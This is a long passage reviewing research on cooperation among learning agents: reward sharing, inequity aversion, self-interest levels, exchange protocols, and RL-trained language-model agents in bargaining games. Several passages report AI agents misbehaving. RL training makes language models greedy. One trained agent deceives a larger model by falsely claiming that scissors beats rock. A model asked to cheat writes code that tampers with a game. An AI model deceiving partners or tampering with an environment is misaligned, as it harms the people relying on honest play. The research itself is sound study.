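These results are weaker evidence against inequity aversion than the table suggests. Wei and colleagues say their inequity-averse agents compare rewards at the previous step, so the agents may lack the smoothing that the original method relies on. The Harvest comparison used a single random seed. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that other agents' rewards can be a noisy signal when an agent has little influence on them, and that they studied only identical agents.

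Another limitation is that Wei and colleagues' agents rarely punish free-riders, and the formula suggests they might even keep working for one. With the Cleanup settings, an agent assigns a value of 3.4 to an outcome where it gets nothing and its partner gets 20, and it prefers this to an outcome where each gets 2. The agents were not tested with unfamiliar partners, so the experiments don't show whether a selfish partner would take advantage of this.

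### Adjusting gradients instead of rewards

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, change how agents learn from rewards without changing the rewards themselves. Each agent estimates two gradients. One is the direction of change in its policy that would most quickly raise its own expected reward, and the other is the direction that would most quickly raise the group's average. It then updates its policy as follows.

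1. If the two gradients don't conflict, the agent follows a weighted sum of them.
2. If they conflict, it checks whether its own expected reward is below the group's average.
3. If so, it follows its own gradient, after removing the part that would lower the group's average. Otherwise it follows the group's gradient, after removing the part that would lower its own reward.

For example, suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers, the agent's own gradient is (2, −1) and the group's is (0, 1). The gradients conflict because a step along either one lowers the other objective. An agent below the average would move along (2, 0), which raises its own reward and leaves the group's average unchanged. An agent above the average would move along (0.4, 0.8), which raises the group's average and leaves its own reward unchanged. A guilty agent is penalised for being ahead, whereas this method only directs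 further improvement towards whoever is behind.

Kim and Sycara prove that neither objective falls if the steps are small enough. They also prove that the gap between each agent's expected reward and the average shrinks to zero if conflicts keep recurring and every agent uses the method. They acknowledge that conflicts may not recur in practice.

The experiments compared the method with six baselines, using four random seeds. In Unfair Coins, two agents each have a colour, and taking a coin of the other's colour costs the other agent 2. Fifteen out of sixteen coins belong to the same agent, so the result can be equal only if that agent gives some up. Cleanup and Harvest each had four agents, two of which started closer to the apples. The table shows equality for the new method and four of the baselines.

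| Training method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Group's average reward | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Weighted sum of gradients | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Conflict-aware gradients | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

In Cleanup, the new method also had the highest minimum reward, and its average reward was similar to that of agents trained to maximize the average. Inequity-averse agents failed to learn the game. In Harvest, their results were marginally more equal than the new method's, but they collected much less. Much of the improvement in Cleanup came from using both gradients, since a plain weighted sum of the two already reached 0.73, and handling conflicts between them added 0.05.

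Xu and colleagues criticise the method for its lack of equilibrium analysis. The proofs don't rule out that an agent could do better for itself by ignoring the group's gradient. Agents must also share their rewards with each other, and the guarantee of equal results fails if even one of them learns differently. Kim and Sycara didn't test this. All their agents used the same method and trained together, so none met an unfamiliar partner.

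## How much reward must agents share before they cooperate?

Inequity aversion penalises an agent for differences between its reward and others' rewards, whereas reward sharing gives it a stake in what the others earn. For the agent to cooperate, that stake must exceed what it would gain by defecting. We can calculate the required stake for simple games, and researchers have estimated it for games like Cleanup and Harvest by training agents at different levels of sharing.

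### The self-interest level

Suppose each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then ends up with

Rᵢ′ = s·Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σⱼ Rⱼ,

where Rᵢ is what it earns in the game and the sum runs over the other agents. For two agents, this is the earlier sharing formula with s = 1 − w. When s is 1, the agents are selfish. When s is 1/n, each receives an equal part of the total, so they all pursue the utilitarian objective.

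The self-interest level is the largest share each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice, whatever the others do. Willis and colleagues introduced this version of it in their 2023 paper, both as a measure of how hard cooperation is in a given game and as a guide to how much a sharing contract must transfer. If cooperating costs an agent L and brings the others G in total, the agent loses s·L and gets back (1 − s)·G/(n − 1). It therefore prefers to cooperate when s is below

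G / (G + (n − 1)L).

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent cooperates whatever its partner does if its weight on the partner's reward is above 0.4. Each agent can therefore keep up to 0.6 of its own reward. The 2023 paper uses a version in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. This halves the gain from defecting against a cooperator, so each agent can keep up to 0.75. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change these limits.

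In a public-goods game, each agent has one unit of money and can pay it into a common fund. The fund pays out k times what it receives, divided equally among all n agents. An agent that doesn't contribute keeps a fraction s of its unit after sharing. If it contributes, every agent gets k/n more, and sharing doesn't change gains that are already equal. The agent therefore contributes when s is below k/n, which is 0.43 for seven agents and k = 3.

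Sharing can also produce partial cooperation. In an example from a 2025 paper by Willis and colleagues, five agents can each contribute one unit to a fund, which multiplies the first half of each unit by 4 and the second half by 2. The agents contribute half a unit when s, the share of its own reward each agent keeps, is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the whole unit when s is below 0.4.

The share of its reward that an agent can keep and still have reason to cooperate usually falls as groups grow. Suppose cooperating always costs an agent 1 and brings the others 3 in total. Each agent can then keep up to 75% of its reward in a group of two, 33% in a group of seven, and only 3% in a group of a hundred. The share falls because agents in larger groups divide the reward they give away among more recipients, so each agent receives less of what any one beneficiary gains.

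A group can avoid this if its members know who affects whom. In a ring where each agent's cooperation helps only one neighbour, equal sharing sends most of what an agent gives away to agents whose behaviour doesn't affect it. If each agent instead gives only to the neighbour that can help it, every agent can keep 0.75 of its reward, however large the ring. Targeted sharing has no advantage when every agent affects every other equally.

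The level concerns only whether agents cooperate, so a contract that achieves cooperation may still divide the rewards in a way that one side disputes. In one of Willis and colleagues' examples, one player's payoffs are three times as large as the other's, so mutual cooperation gives them 9 and 3. A contract that makes cooperation the best choice for both can leave them with 6 each, but the player with the larger payoffs could argue that it contributed more and should get more. Willis and colleagues leave the fairness of such contracts to further work.

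### Seven agents that start out selfish

In 2025, Willis and colleagues estimated how much reward seven agents must share before they cooperate in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest. They first trained a single agent and then added selfish agents one at a time. In Harvest, groups of two to four kept the orchard alive, but groups of five to seven stripped it because each agent bore too little of the damage to hold back.

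The researchers then lowered s in steps and let the agents keep learning at each value. This is a demanding test because the agents have to leave a bad equilibrium, not just avoid one. The table shows the group's total reward, averaged over five runs.

| Share each agent keeps | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

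In Harvest, the total reward nearly doubled when the share each agent kept of its own reward fell from 0.33 to 0.29, and more sharing brought no further gain. In Cleanup, the total peaked at a share of 0.25. Willis and colleagues take 0.29 and 0.25 as their estimates, though the true levels could lie anywhere up to the next step they tested. When an agent keeps 0.29, each of the other six receives only about 0.12, so the agent still values its own apple about two and a half times as much as one that another agent eats. At 0.25, it values its own twice as much.

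In Cleanup, sharing reward changed which agents did the work. A recording from before the agents shared reward shows three of them cleaning the river at the start, leaving once apples appear, and returning only when the apples stop growing. By the end of training, one of the three cleaned full-time, ate no apples, and got its reward from its share of what the other agents earned.

A cleaner like this need not be much worse off than the rest. If each agent keeps 0.25 of its reward and the other six eat equal numbers of apples, the cleaner ends up with 86% as much as each of them. But this assumes that the agents actually transfer rewards. If the sharing existed only in their objectives, the cleaner would score well on its objective while its principal got no apples.

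The estimates are conservative. In a separate test, Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only played alone and had not yet settled into a selfish equilibrium. Groups whose agents kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly.

The agents that cooperated also earned less than the game allowed. Even the most successful Harvest groups collected less in total than one agent had collected alone. Under full sharing, all seven agents would therefore have earned more if one had harvested while the other six stayed in an empty corner.

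### A game that only looked like a dilemma

Sharing did not help in a third game, Externality Mushrooms, which has five agents. A red mushroom gives 1 to whoever eats it, and a green one gives 2, split among all five. An agent that eats a green mushroom gets only 0.4 from it, but each mushroom eaten makes more of the same colour grow, so the others later eat more green ones too, and the first eater gets part of the reward from each. Willis and colleagues found that even selfish agents generally do better by eating green. They also found that the group's total was highest when one agent defected, so the game does not meet their definition of a social dilemma.

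Selfish agents that trained in a full group from the start never learned the benefit of green mushrooms and ate almost only red ones. They learned it only when the researchers added players gradually. This may explain why Guo and colleagues got a different result in SocialJax, where sharing rewards raised the reward in a similar mushroom game from 232 to 415. If their agents had also missed the benefit of green mushrooms, sharing would have helped them find a policy that was already in their own interest. An improvement from sharing therefore doesn't prove that the agents' interests conflicted.

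### How the level varies between games

Guo and colleagues trained agents at five levels of reward sharing, from none to full. At the middle level, another agent's reward counts half as much as the agent's own. The researchers then looked for the lowest level that achieved at least 95% of the best result. The last column of the table converts that level into the share each agent keeps.

| Game | Agents | No sharing | Others count half | Full sharing | Share kept |
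|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | 39 | 162 | 164 | 0.67 |
| Coop Mining | 6 | 446 | 741 | 726 | 0.44 |
| Cleanup | 7 | 0 | 1,780 | 970 | 0.25 |
| Gift Refinement | 5 | 105 | 299 | 505 | 0.20 |
| Harvest, two rooms | 7 | 71 | 311 | 338 | 0.18 |
| Harvest, open | 7 | 67 | 283 | 420 | 0.14 |

The result for Coins agrees with the theory. When an agent takes a coin of the other agent's colour, it earns 1 and the other agent loses 2, so the formula gives a level of two thirds, meaning that each agent keeps two thirds of its own reward. At that level, an agent gains nothing on balance by taking the coin, and the group did almost as well as under full sharing. When each agent kept 0.8, the group's reward was only 93.

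The figure for Cleanup matches the earlier estimate, but the figure for open Harvest does not. In open Harvest, Willis and colleagues' agents could keep 0.29 of their own reward, while Guo and colleagues' agents did best under full sharing. The two teams used different maps, training procedures and criteria for success, so such an estimate depends on how agents learn the game as well as on the game itself. Guo and colleagues leave a formal estimate of the level to future work.

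Learning also affects the results in Gift Refinement. When an agent gives away a token, the recipient gets three. If agents count others' rewards at half weight, the giver loses 1 and gains 1.5, so giving should be worthwhile as long as the recipient has room for the tokens. Yet agents earned far more under full sharing. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a strong temptation to free-ride, but by this calculation the incentive to give was sufficient at half weight, so the agents may have been slow to learn that giving was worthwhile.

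The same study tested *social value orientation*, which sets a target for the balance between an agent's reward and the average reward of the others. The balance is an angle, θ = arctan(r̄/r), where r is the agent's own reward and r̄ is the others' average. The agent maximises

U = r − v·|θ* − θ|,

where θ* is the target angle and v sets the strength of the penalty. A target of 0° is individualistic, 45° aims for equal rewards, and 90° is altruistic.

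Aiming for equality worked almost as well as altruism in Coins, with rewards of 160 and 162, but much worse in Cleanup, with rewards of 51 and 1,411. The comparison somewhat favours altruism because Guo and colleagues chose the penalty's strength at 90° and kept it for the other angles. In open Harvest, altruistic agents earned 255, compared with 420 under full sharing, because they sometimes left apples for others and nobody picked them.

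### Why sharing everything can do worse

In Cleanup, full sharing yielded little more than half as much as the middle setting. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty an agent has in telling which rewards it caused under full sharing, since an apple another agent eats on the far side of the map counts as much as one it eats itself. If the harvests of seven agents vary independently and by the same amount, then under full sharing the other six contribute six times as much random variation to an agent's reward as its own harvest does. If each agent keeps 0.25, they contribute 1.5 times as much.

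When agents share the total reward, one may learn to idle while others work. Its reward depends mostly on what the others do, so training can reinforce idling whenever they happen to do well, even though useful work would raise the total and so the agent's own reward.

This problem grows with the size of the team, according to *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026). The paper compares a shared reward with an estimate of one agent's contribution to the result. For one role, the estimate was 41% as noisy as the shared reward when the team had three agents and 9% as noisy when it had nine. A less noisy signal did not improve training with three agents, but with nine, agents that learned from their estimated contribution did better in 24 of 30 comparisons.

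Idle agents also appear in teams of language models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists them among five recurring failures. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a pair of agents, one to plan and the other to carry out the reasoning, using a single reward for the final answer. They measured each agent's contribution by blocking the model's access to one step and checking how much the next step changed. Before training, both agents contributed substantially. Afterwards, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank or repeated the planner, and the pair's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4.

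Shared reward was only part of the cause of the idling. The training formula averaged over the number of turns, which favoured short conversations, and an agent that adds nothing helps keep a conversation short. Removing this bias reduced the idling but did not end it. Telling the agents not to give trivial answers raised the score to 75.6, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

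A team can nevertheless learn from a fully shared reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to run small organisations in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. Every agent learned from the same collective result, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. The average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

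The agents in these organisations were all copies of one model, as were Zhang and colleagues' two agents, so that alone can't explain the difference. The time limit may be one reason. An idle specialist leaves less work finished before the deadline, whereas idling in the two-agent team shortened the conversation, and the formula favoured shorter conversations. Zarov and colleagues also used large batches of training data and introduced longer tasks gradually, but did not test which of these choices mattered.

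A designer can also combine a team reward with a separate reward for each role. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) does this for two agents, one that writes code and one that tests it. Both share a reward for how well the finished program works. The coder also earns a reward for its own code, and the tester earns one for writing tests that a correct program passes. Each agent gets feedback on its own work, but the designer has to know what good work in each role looks like.

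### When only one agent cares about the rest

In the experiments so far, every agent shared on the same terms. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that in a two-player stag hunt, one agent that cares about its partner can be enough for cooperation, but the partner still has to discover how to cooperate. In one of their games, both agents had to step on a moving stag at the same moment. This rarely happened by chance early in training, and making one agent care about the other helped little.

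Groups of five were harder to influence. When four agents interacted only with a central fifth agent, making that agent care about the others greatly increased the chance that all five would hunt stag. When all five interacted with one another, a single agent had limited influence.

In the weakest-link game, even five such agents coordinated poorly. Each agent chooses an effort level from 0 to 5 and receives A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. If the others all choose 2, an agent that raises its effort from 2 to 3 lowers its own payoff by 1 and helps nobody, because the lowest effort is still 2. When A is above 1, an agent that knows the others' choices does best to match the lowest of them, whether it is selfish or cares about the group, so sharing rewards doesn't change its best reply. The agents need some assurance that everyone will raise their effort together.

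### Gifts, traded shares and incentive payments

Fixed sharing requires a binding commitment, because an agent that has just earned a large reward has an incentive to keep it. Researchers have tried several other ways for agents to reward each other.

| Method | What an agent gives | Needs a binding commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sharing | A set share of everything it earns | Yes |
| Traded reward shares | A stake in its future rewards, for a price | Yes |
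| Gifts | A fixed amount, whenever it chooses | No |
| Learned incentive payments | An amount that depends on what the other agent did | No, if it pays at once |
| Exchange protocols | Adjustments to the rewards that agents learn from | Yes, to following the protocol |

Gifting adds an action that rewards another agent. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two versions. In one, each gift comes out of the giver's own reward. In the other, the giver has a fixed budget of gifts per episode that don't reduce its reward. The first version needs no outside source of reward, but a selfish agent will give only if it learns that gifts change the recipient's behaviour in the giver's favour. If the gifts in the second version were real payments, someone else would have to fund the budget.

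Traded shares let one agent buy a stake in another's future rewards. The two have to agree on a price, and the seller has to hand over that share of the rewards when they arrive. Fixed sharing requires no price and only one decision, made before the game. Gifts and incentive payments need no promise about the future, but the agents have to decide how much to give in every possible situation.

With learned incentive payments, each agent learns to give the others rewards that lead them to act in ways that benefit it. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with two exchange protocols. In the first, agents exchange tokens that add or subtract a fixed amount of reward. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a token has to be worth at least 1 to make cooperation the best choice. If all the payoffs were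 ten times as large, it would have to be worth at least 10.

Altmann and colleagues' own protocol avoids this problem by using differences in reward.

1. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported figure.
3. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own.

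If a defector repeatedly gets 5 while a cooperator gets 0, the reply is −5, and the protocol swaps their payoffs, so the defector's adjusted reward is 0 and the cooperator's is 5. Cooperating then yields more than defecting whether the other agent cooperates (3 versus 0) or defects (5 versus 1), and rescaling the rewards doesn't change this.

When rewards stayed the same, both protocols led to high cooperation in Coins and in a twelve-agent version of Harvest. The researchers then changed the size of the rewards during training, for example by steadily increasing or decreasing them. Agents that exchanged tokens cooperated much less in all but one case. Learned payments sustained cooperation only in the four-agent version of Coins. The new protocol recovered even from temporary dips. Inequity aversion never beat selfish learning in Coins, though the researchers used the weights from Hughes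 and colleagues' original experiments rather than tuning them for each game. They did not test fixed sharing, which in theory should also work under these changes because the self-interest level stays the same when all rewards grow or shrink together.

The new protocol depends on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could send false replies and so impose undeserved penalties on others. They argue that refusing to take part gives an agent no stable advantage, but they judge this by the adjusted rewards. A principal who cares only about what its agent earns in the game itself could switch the adjustments off.

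An agent may refuse to make a commitment even when commitments can be enforced. In Willis and colleagues' version of Chicken, a driver gets 4 by driving on when the other swerves, and 3 if both swerve. A driver that expects the other to swerve anyway would lose 1 by signing a contract that makes both swerve, so it has no reason to sign.

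## Does the cooperation survive partners that do not share the objective?

Most of the experiments so far trained a group of agents together and then scored that same group. A company that sends an agent out to bargain can't arrange its partners in this way. The agent will mostly meet agents that other people built, and some of those will take whatever they can get. Three tests matter here, and papers often blur them:

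- Training partners: agents learn together, and researchers measure how well that group does.
- Unfamiliar cooperators: the agent meets partners that are willing to cooperate but learned to do so elsewhere.
- Selfish partners that adapt: the partner cares only about its own reward and learns how to get more of it from this particular agent.

Success on one test doesn't carry over to the others. Agents that trained together may share a convention, such as who cleans first, that a new partner doesn't know, even if it is equally willing to cooperate. An agent that copes with a partner that always defects may still lose to one that probes for weaknesses. Baker (2020) adds in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* that nobody can predict how agents that see only cooperation in training will react to defection.

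The next table shows which tests researchers appear to have run for each objective, whatever the outcome. Conditional cooperation, in the last row, is a behavior rather than an objective. It means cooperating with cooperators and withdrawing from defectors.

| | Training partners | Unfamiliar cooperators | Selfish partners that adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Yes | Only combined with tit-for-tat | No |
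| Inequity aversion | Yes | No | Yes, as learners in the same group |
| Reward sharing | Yes | In part | Yes, in stag hunts |
| Conditional cooperation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When inequity-averse agents interact with selfish learners, the outcome depends on the type of penalty. In Cleanup, selfish agents exploited agents with a guilt penalty, which applies when an agent earns more than others. In Harvest, a single agent with an envy penalty, which applies when it earns less than others, restrained four selfish ones.

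The maximin results in Cleanup come from one program that ran all ten agents, so no partner had other aims. The same limit applies to earlier experiments in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), where a language model wrote better programs when it saw measures such as equality as well as the average reward. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, total reward in Cleanup rose from 1.79 to 2.75 per step, and equality rose from 0.13 to 0.54. The study also tested exploitation of the software, though not of partners. When Gallego asked a model to cheat, it wrote programs that tampered with the game in one agent's favour. The group's welfare scores improved as well, so good welfare scores don't rule out cheating.

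### Among strangers

Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind and collaborators, is the best-known attempt to measure how well agents do with partners they have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios.

1. Researchers train a population of agents in one of the games, by any method they like.
2. They mix some of these agents with a background population that the agents have never encountered and that does not learn during the test.
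3. They score the average reward of the trained agents only.

The test shows whether trained agents keep cooperating when a few strangers join them or, if the trained agents are the minority, whether they can learn the conventions of the group they join. In one scenario, four agents that prefer red berries join twelve that plant green ones. Berries ripen faster when one colour dominates, so the newcomers do best by planting green too. In Cleanup, some background agents clean only if others do.

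Agapiou and colleagues trained selfish agents and "prosocial" ones, which maximised the group's average reward (full reward sharing). Overall, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones. But in Cleanup only the prosocial agents did significantly better than agents that acted at random, and they also did best in the open version of Harvest and in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The researchers conclude that an agent good at the whole suite would have to balance self-interest and concern for others according to the situation.

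Agapiou and colleagues point to the familiar difficulties of learning from a shared reward to explain the prosocial agents' poor overall result, so it shouldn't be read as proof that strangers exploited them. The score also leaves out any gains to the strangers. Because the background agents never learn, even a good score can't establish that an agent would resist exploitation by a partner that adapts to it.

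The layout of a game can matter as much as the agents' objectives. A single defector is enough to ruin the open version of Harvest for trained cooperators, but it took more than one to ruin the two-room version that Guo and colleagues tested. After a lone defector had stripped one room of apples, it still had to find its way into the other, which left some apples for the cooperators.

More recent evidence raises doubts about whether high scores in such tests measure cooperation. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, re-analysed a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams entered agents for 51 unseen scenarios. The top entries tended to score well in scenarios that demanded little cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries seemed to cooperate better. According to the organisers, the winner had hard-coded its strategy for particular games. A contest that ranks agents by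 their own reward will favour such entries unless most of its scenarios reward cooperation.

### Cooperation with conditions

Tit-for-tat, the simplest form of conditional cooperation, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Here is how it compares with unconditional cooperation over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Agent | Against a copy of itself | Against a constant defector | What the defector gets |
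|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 14 |
| Always defects | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Against the constant defector, tit-for-tat scores one point less than defecting throughout would, because it cooperates in the first round. But it can earn 30 with a willing partner, and it gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate. A partner that defects once gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round, when it has to cooperate while tit-for-tat defects in order to restore cooperation. If the chance of another round is at least two thirds, a selfish partner does no better on average by defecting.

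A maximin agent behaves much like a conditional cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in every game. It gives way in Chicken and accepts almost any offer in the ultimatum game.

Learning agents rarely discover reciprocity unaided. Baker's 2020 experiments were an early attempt to produce it without programming it in. Each training episode divided the agents into random groups whose members shared random amounts of reward with each other. Each agent got only noisy information about who was sharing with whom. Baker expected this uncertainty to teach the agents to reciprocate, because an agent that doesn't know whether another is a friend or a rival has to watch how the other behaves.

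Baker tested the trained agents in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with no reward sharing and no noise, so each was playing for itself. They still mostly cooperated with each other, and they defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. Agents trained selfishly ended up always defecting. Reciprocity never emerged when the agents in a group shared their rewards equally and knew it. Equal sharing is the utilitarian objective, and agents that know they have identical interests have no reason to learn how to treat a defector.

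In groups of three, some agents also learned, though less reliably, from watching others, and were more likely to defect against a stranger they had seen defect against someone else. In one test, an agent that had built up a good record with one partner cooperated with that partner more often than with a known defector, but far from always.

### What ordinary training does to language models

Unlike these agents, language models already know a good deal about cooperation before such training begins. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this knowledge protects them. They trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three games, using standard reinforcement learning. Each model played against itself, and each side maximised its own reward over ten rounds.

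- The repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt called the moves A and B so that the models would not simply recognise the game.
- Split No-Comm, in which two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both know the values. If they ask for more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to what it asked for.
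- Trust-and-Split, in which they divide ten coins. Each agent holds a secret rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each sends one message before making its claim.

In Trust-and-Split, the pair does best if both tell the truth and the winner takes all the coins. Each agent wins half the time, so each averages 50 per round. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

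In every game and with every model, training led to greed because each side learned to raise its own reward, though nobody had asked the models to be greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began by earning more than two defectors would, but their earnings gradually fell to that level. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to report their hands honestly and then claim every coin.

Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both rewards, which is the utilitarian objective. Paired with each other in Trust-and-Split, these agents earned 49.9 each, almost the maximum. Paired with the greedy agents, they earned 17.5 and their partners earned 50.6. They would have done better by being greedy themselves. Compared with the 49.9 that two cooperators each earn, the greedy agents gained only 0.7, while the cooperators lost 32.4.

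The agents also seem to have given away more than cooperation requires. Under the game's rules, an agent that claims all the coins when it has the winning hand, and none otherwise, gets 25 against a partner that always claims everything. These agents had trained only with partners that shared their objective, so they may have had no reason to learn to insist on the coins when a partner claimed them too.

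### A method that makes reciprocity learnable

To get cooperation without this weakness, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that some of them had helped to develop for small neural networks. Standard training makes a move more likely if things went better than expected for the agent afterwards. Call that difference the agent's advantage, Aₜ, in round t, and let Bₜ be its partner's advantage. Advantage Alignment instead weights the move by

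Aₜ + βγ·Bₜ·(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …),

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum in brackets measures how well recent rounds have gone for the agent. If they went well, the agent learns to make moves that benefit its partner. If they went badly, it learns to avoid them.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and a generous move lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If the previous round went 2 better than expected for the agent, the move's weight is −1 + 0.9 × 3 × 1.8, or about 3.9, so training encourages generosity. If the round went 2 worse than expected, the weight is about −5.9, and training discourages it. The method assumes that the partner tends to choose whatever raises its own payoff, so the self-interested agent gains by rewarding cooperation.

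The table shows average rewards per round for agents built on one Qwen model, over eight training runs. Where the two agents' rewards differ, the first number is for the agent named first. In Split No-Comm, the researchers wrote the cooperators and the greedy agents by hand. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators are the agents trained on the sum of rewards.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
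|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | about 128 | 49.9 |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

Against greedy partners, the Advantage Alignment agents earned only slightly less than greedy agents would have. With each other, they earned much more than greedy agents do, but less than cooperators. They fell short of cooperators partly because the agents ended up greedy in two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs. The other six runs must have averaged about 46.

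A partner trained elsewhere may be easier to resist than one trained against the agent it faces, so Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against several fixed opponents. It learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, within about 50 training steps. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had the same result. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate, because nothing else earned it more.

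This is the most direct evidence so far that a language-model agent can be both cooperative and hard to exploit. The training method is also useful to a developer who controls only their own agent. Training requires the partner's rewards, but the developer already has these because the training partner is a copy or an earlier version of the same agent. The agent doesn't need its partner's rewards once it is deployed.

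The method is not yet dependable. All three runs on Olmo, a model from another family, broke down under the same settings. Without practice games against earlier versions of itself, the model returned to greedy play in Split No-Comm. All the games had two players. The larger models that gave in are more than a year old and were running at low reasoning effort, so current models may be harder to fool.

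Telling models to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not lead to robust cooperation in the two splitting games. Without such instructions, models seem to reciprocate only weakly. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, each play 2,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself. A model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's.

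Part of this may be because the models knew when the game would end, which gives a selfish player a reason to defect from the start. But when Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by the same number, which leaves the game strategically unchanged, rates of cooperation shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. The known ending can't explain that shift. At the smallest stakes, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. An owner who relies on a model's ordinary dispositions for protection could get quite different behaviour by quoting prices in cents instead of dollars.

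### Fairness as the target, reciprocity as the protection

One proposal is to let a fairness objective decide what an agent aims for and let reciprocity protect it from partners that don't cooperate. The results above support the second part, since reciprocity protects agents well, but they also show that it doesn't make agents fair. In Split No-Comm, the Advantage Alignment agents scored 134.0 against unconditional cooperators, who scored 102.7, because the agents had no reason to take less from partners that never retaliate.

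Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, built agents that follow the proposal literally. The designer picks a welfare function, such as the sum or the minimum, then trains a punishment policy and a pair of cooperative policies that maximise the welfare function. The agent follows its policy from the cooperative pair until it detects that its partner has departed from the other policy, and then it punishes. To do this, it has to know its partner's rewards even after deployment, which a company's agent often won't.

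Baker also warns that tit-for-tat agents may never recover from a mistake. Suppose two of them are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other copies the defection in the next round, just as the first returns to cooperation, and from then on they take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. A second accident may restore cooperation or lock both into defection, where each gets 1 per round. If accidents keep happening, however rarely, the long-run average is 2.25.

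Forgiving some defections breaks the cycle, but forgiving too many lets the partner exploit the agent. If an agent lets a defection pass with probability f, a partner that defects once still gains 2 immediately, but its expected loss in the next round falls from 3 to 3(1 − f). When many more rounds are likely, the agent can forgive up to about a third of defections before its partner starts to profit from them. In Piche and colleagues' printed sample games, the agents resumed cooperation soon after the partner did. Those examples don't show what two such agents would do if each was waiting for the other to cooperate first.

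Punishment is also harder to target in a group. If an agent stops cleaning the river in Cleanup because one member is free-riding, it harms everyone who did their share. Fines can target the free-rider alone, but groups of envious agents shot at each other in Harvest, which suggests that fines bring back the risk of endless retaliation.

The most serious difficulty is that agents with different objectives can fail to cooperate even if neither makes a mistake or tries to cheat. Stastny and colleagues use a game in which two agents each choose B or S and get nothing unless they choose the same. If both choose B, they get 4 and 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. A utilitarian agent plays B to maximise the sum, and an egalitarian agent plays S to maximise the minimum, so together they get 0, although each would cooperate perfectly with a copy of itself. Each sees the other departing from what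 it considers fair, so punishment only prolongs the failure.

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to let an agent accept more than one standard of fairness and switch between them depending on how its partner behaves. This significantly increased cooperation in their experiments, but they also identify a trade-off that the remedy can't remove. An agent that accepts more standards can cooperate with more partners, but its partners can also more easily insist on the standard that suits them. In this game, an agent that would accept either outcome gets 1 instead of 2 from a partner that holds out for B.

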